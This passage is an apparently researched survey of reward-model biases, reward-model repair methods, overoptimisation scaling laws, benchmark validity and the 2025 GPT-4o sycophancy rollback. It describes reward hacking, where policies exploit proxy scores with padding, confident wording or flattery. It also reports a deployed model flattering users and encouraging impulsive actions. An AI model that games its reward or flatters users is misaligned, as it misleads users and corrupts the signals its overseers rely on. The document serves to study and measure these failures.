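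In these studies the researchers decided in advance which features to test, so they could miss others. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the features. The language model receives two responses to the same prompt and the reward model's ranking of them, then lists behaviours that might explain the ranking, such as breaking a process into steps.

Another language model then tests each explanation with two edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The explainer then trains with DPO on pairs in which the chosen explanation passed both tests and the rejected one did not.

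For one reward model, FsfairX, the share of explanations that passed both tests rose from 32% before this training to 48% after it. The share was 36% for GPT-4o without this training and 21% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. Even the best explainer was wrong about at least one direction more than half the time. The tests also use single rewrites, without RATE's correction, so some explanations may have passed or failed because of accidental changes in the rewrites.

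From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving the answer:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning related topics nobody asked about
- more decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty.

They illustrate the last of these with a question about a model's expected accuracy. Both versions answer "around 70%", but the edited one adds a confidence level of roughly 80–90%, for which the prompt provides no basis. In other cases a numerical range or a related topic could be what the user needs, so preferring these behaviours is a fault only when they add nothing.

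### Repairs and their side effects

If a reward model overvalues a feature, a developer can add training pairs in which the feature appears in the worse response. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and in two cases they added some pairs from Chatbot Arena.

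Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement was uneven, as the following changes in percentage points show.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred the response with more of it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
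| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. The added pairs always penalise the feature, so they lower its scores even when the reward model already favours it no more than people do. This was true of structure and sycophancy, where the repair probably went too far. A developer needs human judgments of the edited pairs to know when to stop.

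Some of the benefit of such repairs may come simply from more training. He and colleagues checked this by training one copy of each reward model on pairs aimed at the six behaviours and another on the same amount of general preference data. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8% with the targeted pairs and to 74.8% with the general ones. RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7% with the targeted pairs and to 76.2% with the general ones. General data thus produced about 60% of the targeted pairs' gain for FsfairX and about 70% for RM-Mistral-7B. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

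The newest reward model in the study, a small member of the Skywork-V2 series, started at 76.9% and gained only about one point. Its developers had selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million, and this larger effort may have left fewer flaws to correct. But Fein and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some from the same series, and still found biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty, answer position, sycophancy and the style of particular language models.

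#### Reweighting the original pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted existing training pairs instead of writing new ones. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In its Easy pairs the correct response is more elaborate, in its Normal pairs the styles match, and in its Hard pairs the incorrect response is more elaborate. A reward model trained on Skywork from Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.6% of Easy pairs but 42.4% of Hard pairs, so when the incorrect response was more elaborate, the model preferred it more often than not.

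The method estimates how each training pair affects performance on these three groups:

1. Starting from the trained reward model, the researchers sample many versions with slightly different weights that still fit the training data well.
2. For every version, they measure the loss on each training pair and on each RM-Bench group. If versions with a lower loss on a certain pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard group, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. This estimated effect is the pair's susceptibility.
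3. They calculate the smallest change in weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, which rises if the model relies less on style.
4. They train a new reward model from the start with these weights. About 5% of the weights come out negative, and for those pairs they swap the chosen and rejected responses.

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Accuracy on Normal pairs, where style gives no clue, fell by 1.5. The new reward model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising correct answers. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, so the Hard gain may be smaller on other tests.

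The repair also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs whose prompts sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs train a reward model not to favour needless refusals, but they also train it to favour longer responses. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and had reversed more than a quarter of their labels. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the fall shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the gain on Hard pairs remained.

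They also tried a more detailed target that separated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. RewardBench 2 served as a partly independent check.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy pairs that need an answer, not a refusal | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 76.0% |
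| Detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 94.6% | 73.1% |

The detailed target avoided the problem with refusals, but it gained less on Hard pairs and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Reber and colleagues suspected a similar trade-off in a reward model whose developers had tried to correct several biases in FsfairX. By RATE's estimate, the model's bias towards length had fallen less than simple averages suggested, and it might now penalise complexity. Developers who check only the bias they are trying to correct would miss such changes.

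Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, so reusing the same weights for other reward models would save computing time. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same pairs. How much a preference pair contributes to a bias apparently depends on the base model as well as the pair.

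### Scoring every one-word answer

Base models can influence more than a reward model's response to style. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in values by asking "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranking every possible one-token answer by its score. A token is a word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. Because all the answers respond to the same prompt, a prompt offset cannot affect the ranking.

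They did this for ten released reward models based on Llama or Gemma. Two came from the same developer and used the same preference data, yet their rankings were quite different. The Gemma-based one ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one.

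Some words for groups of people also scored very low. The researchers checked the scores against rankings from a website where more than 12,000 users had compared about 7,500 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Some difference is expected, because the users were not a representative sample and had answered a different question, "Which do you rank higher?", but this gap is among the largest the researchers found.

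They suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in rejected responses in safety data, so reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. A search for short sequences with extreme scores offers some support. For one reward model, sequences containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers both to the question about the greatest thing and to one about the worst thing. A reward model that had learned to associate a group with badness should have scored its name highly as an answer to the second question. The low scores on both questions look more like a penalty on the word itself. This could still do harm if a policy learned to avoid mentioning the group.

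Unexpectedly, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For some reward models, this remained true after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the words were. Base models learn to give common words higher probabilities, so the pattern may be left over from pretraining.

### Reward models with different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the base model's influence more systematically. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

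Among the ten released reward models, those based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

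The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect what the words stand for rather than a preference for certain words in any answer. The researchers also compared five moral themes from a second dictionary. Scores for care words reversed in the same way, but scores for authority, loyalty and sanctity words did not, so it is less clear that those scores reflect values.

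Released reward models differ in developer, size and training data as well as in base model. In the 2025 study, the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard explained most of the similarities between the rankings they produced, and base model had little statistically clear effect beyond that. The 2026 study therefore trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both.

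With the Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Much of the change came from the models moving toward each other, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". With another dataset, the gap shrank as the researchers added more pairs, and it took about 100,000 pairs to mostly disappear.

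More data did not always have this effect. A third reward model, based on Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its difference from the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Released Llama- and Gemma-based models also differed clearly, even though their developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers had added a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. The number of pairs needed to remove an inherited difference therefore depends on the base models and the training method.

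#### Tracing the difference to the base models

The researchers found the same pattern in the base models before any reward training. When asked about the greatest thing, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, and Gemma did the same for communion words. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text.

They also compared the two models with a formula related to DPO, which treats the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as a score. If p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's, the score is

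½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

The first factor keeps out words to which both models assign tiny probabilities, since a meaningless difference between those probabilities could produce a huge log-ratio. Of the more than 85,000 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

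Few annotators have to choose between a response that values freedom and an otherwise identical one that values love, so a reward model can fit nearly all the preference data whichever value it ranks higher. The base model then helps determine the scores, much as it may help make scores comparable across prompts when the annotators' comparisons do not. Neither ranking is a mistake by the annotators' standard, but a developer who picks a base model only for its accuracy is also choosing between such values without asking anyone about them.

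It is unclear how far the findings extend to ordinary responses. Single-word responses give a reward model little to judge, and few users ask for them. When Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers with extreme scores, they found similar themes, but many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical strings with emojis that no policy would normally produce. The new reward models were also small, and they were trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference. The pattern appears in released models with up to 27 billion parameters, but this does not show that the base model alone causes it at that size.

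The editing experiments are more realistic because they use full responses, but language models wrote the edits. A language model may make a response vague or agreeable in different ways than a person would, and a reward model may score text written by people differently. Double rewriting does not solve this problem, because it ensures only that both versions have passed through the same language model.

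## What training runs and a deployed model show

Experiments with edited responses show which qualities raise a reward model's score, but only for responses that researchers thought to test. Optimising a policy against the score is a harder test, because the policy can produce high-scoring responses that nobody anticipated. This optimisation also shows whether a policy with higher scores is actually better.

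### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the standard experiment at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score during training.

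They expressed how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The average gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

The constants α and β are fitted to the results. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value.

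For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula puts the gold score 0.83 above its starting value at n = 10, 1.00 above it at the peak near n = 147, and 0.66 above it at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 responses, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, however, and the gold model makes mistakes too. Of 30,000 responses, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge.

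Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy do not explain the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is an increase in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

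The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gold model may also differ from what people want, so human-judged quality could peak earlier than the gold score does.

### Later work on the curves

The reinforcement learning curve also fits direct alignment methods such as DPO, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's choices in place of gold scores. Doing without a separate reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation.

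Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Their argument treats training as picking the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses. Letting the policy move further therefore helps only until K is roughly log M. A developer who collects ten times as much data can raise K by only about 2.3.

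The researchers tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score, but log M without the square root often fitted nearly as well. They added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results do not separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also used no human preferences and selected among existing responses instead of training a policy.

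Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their gold model had learned to predict which stories received more votes on Reddit. Smaller generative reward models then learned from the gold model's choices, and either gave a verdict immediately or reasoned first. At every size, the reward models that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with verdict-only reward models were rated higher by the gold model. Similarly, within one training run, a reward model saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%.

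The gold model may have been biased toward the verdict-only judges, because it was also a verdict-only model from the same family. When the researchers had another model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side began with the same line, so a high gold rating evidently does not guarantee the variety readers might want.

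Training results also depend on the optimiser. With one verdict-only judge, reducing DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. A policy may turn out badly because of the reward model or the training settings, and a single run is not enough to tell which.

### Predicting results from a benchmark

Training runs are expensive, so developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark first. The original RewardBench became a poor guide to RLHF results as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

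Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, designed a harder successor. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. They cover six areas:

- factual accuracy
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u"
- mathematics
- safety, including when to refuse
- focus, or whether a response stays on topic
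- ties, where several answers are equally correct.

In the first five areas, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and it succeeds if the good one gets the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. Reward models typically score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

The ties section also tests the gaps between scores. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" should both score higher than any wrong answer and close to each other. If the correct answers score between 2.0 and 2.6 and the best wrong answer scores 1.0, the reward model does well, because the gap of 1.0 between the lowest correct answer and the best wrong one exceeds the spread of 0.6 among correct answers. The test does not detect prompt offsets.

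Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts best-of-n results by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests. The models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average performance on those tests. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones for this use, but weaker evidence that it can help choose between two of the best, because the correlation covers models of widely varying quality.

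The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. The researchers trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar data reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies at about the DPO level. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, before any later decline, which may hide some differences between the reward models.

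Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. The main reason appeared to be a mismatch between their base model and the policy. The policy started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, and reward models built from Llama's instruction-tuned model did much worse with it than those built from the Tulu model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used for the policy also made results worse. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own setup instead of using the finished model.

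Benchmarks can also miss failures of generative reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compares two that had similar benchmark scores and were used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving on outside tests in one run, and its performance collapsed in the other.

### Perfect rankings that train slowly

Accuracy can be a poor guide partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of learning depends on the variance of the scores across responses the policy is likely to produce. If those responses all get nearly the same score, the policy changes slowly.

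Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. The policy gives A and B almost 50% of the time each and almost never gives C.

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| Inaccurate | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1 of 3 | 0.25 |

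If we ignore C and write the probability of A as σ(z), the gradient of the expected score with respect to z is

P(A) × P(B) × [score of A − score of B].

The gradient is 0.005 with the accurate reward model and 0.25 with the inaccurate one. A single gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 50% to 50.1% in the first case and to 56.2% in the second. The policy improves faster with the inaccurate model because the one comparison that model gets right is the one that currently matters. In a long enough run, however, the policy would sample C, the worst response, and learn to give it.

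GRPO would remove the speed difference in this example because it rescales each prompt's scores. But the theorem applies to ordinary policy gradients, where the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the average variance. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

To test this, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard. They trained five proxies on its choices and built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. This compressed version ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.111. A proxy trained entirely on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.630 and ranked just 66% of pairs of such responses correctly. Yet training with the compressed version raised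 true scores considerably more slowly than training with the less accurate proxies.

Across these reward models, the gain in true score after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had designed one of them to be accurate but slow. In the first few passes, some proxies worked better than training on the true scores directly. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

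Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate one policy's typical responses well and another's poorly. When the researchers paired four released reward models with several policies, the best reward model differed between policies. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that a match between reward model and policy mattered. But the reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains only in its own score, not in true score, because it was too inaccurate.

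Best-of-n does not have this problem, since a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal for it. For reinforcement learning, some ranking errors are harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures of accuracy that weight errors by how much they harm training. These measures usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

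### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Even for best-of-n, a developer can measure the wrong kind of accuracy. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores, but the correlation was only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved just 21% of the improvement in average quality that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice.

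The overall correlation was higher because some prompts had better responses than others, and the judge's scores often reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Capturing these differences can help with pooled selection, but not with choosing among responses to the same prompt.

The judge also gave the same score to 67% of the pairs. Landesberg gives an example with four responses whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The shared score may correctly rate all four as fairly good, but it doesn't help identify the best one.

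In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking for direct comparisons cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. The 500 easy pairs in that test raised the figures for both methods. But in stricter tests with four responses and a limit on compute, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

Landesberg repeated the main test with five judges on 500 prompts. All had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, though the best, GPT-5.2, reached 0.70 within prompts and 69% of the possible gain. The results also depended heavily on the choice of test responses. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at distinguishing similar responses. The reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality, so the percentages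 could change with a better standard.

### Specialised metrics as a baseline

A reward model can rank first on a benchmark because nobody has tested a better tool on it. Researchers in translation and summarisation have long built metrics for particular qualities. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* describes two experiments that compare these metrics with general language models.

One test used difficult pairs from a multilingual version of RewardBench, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, was right on 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From English to German it scored 68%, ahead of GPT-4o at 61% and just behind another language model, Aya Expanse 32B, at 69%. It did worse than both language models on translations into English. From Chinese to English,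 for example, it scored 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. A small specialised model can therefore match or beat much larger ones on some parts of a benchmark but not others.

The second experiment compared automated and human judgments of whether the original article supported a summary's claims. On 7,793 summaries, a metric trained for this task correlated at 0.59 with human judgments, while language models given the annotators' instructions reached 0.42 to 0.50. The metric had an advantage because it was trained on judgments from the same dataset, including any peculiarities in how those annotators applied the instructions. The two strongest reasoning models agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human annotators. Agreement between model judges is therefore weak evidence that they measure what people measure.

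### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reports that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

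OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had previously discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company released the update because of the positive user results, despite the testers' doubts.

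The cause of the behaviour is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused it. OpenAI believes these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

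The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, it can raise both the training reward and the test result while the advice gets worse. The expert testers applied a different criterion, which may be why some of them noticed something was wrong.

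In experiments with edited pairs, reward models chose the agreeable response slightly less often than people did. This fits OpenAI's belief that its primary signal had restrained sycophancy but is not evidence about that signal, which the company has not described in detail.

To find out whether the user ratings caused the change, OpenAI would have to train the update again without them, changing nothing else. Its account includes no such comparison. The ratings may have measured the wrong quality, which would be a failure of validity in the reward signal. They may have been a reasonable measure that OpenAI weighted too heavily, which would be a mistake in how it combined its signals. Or they may have caused trouble only in combination with the other changes. Either of the first two problems could produce the same flattering model.
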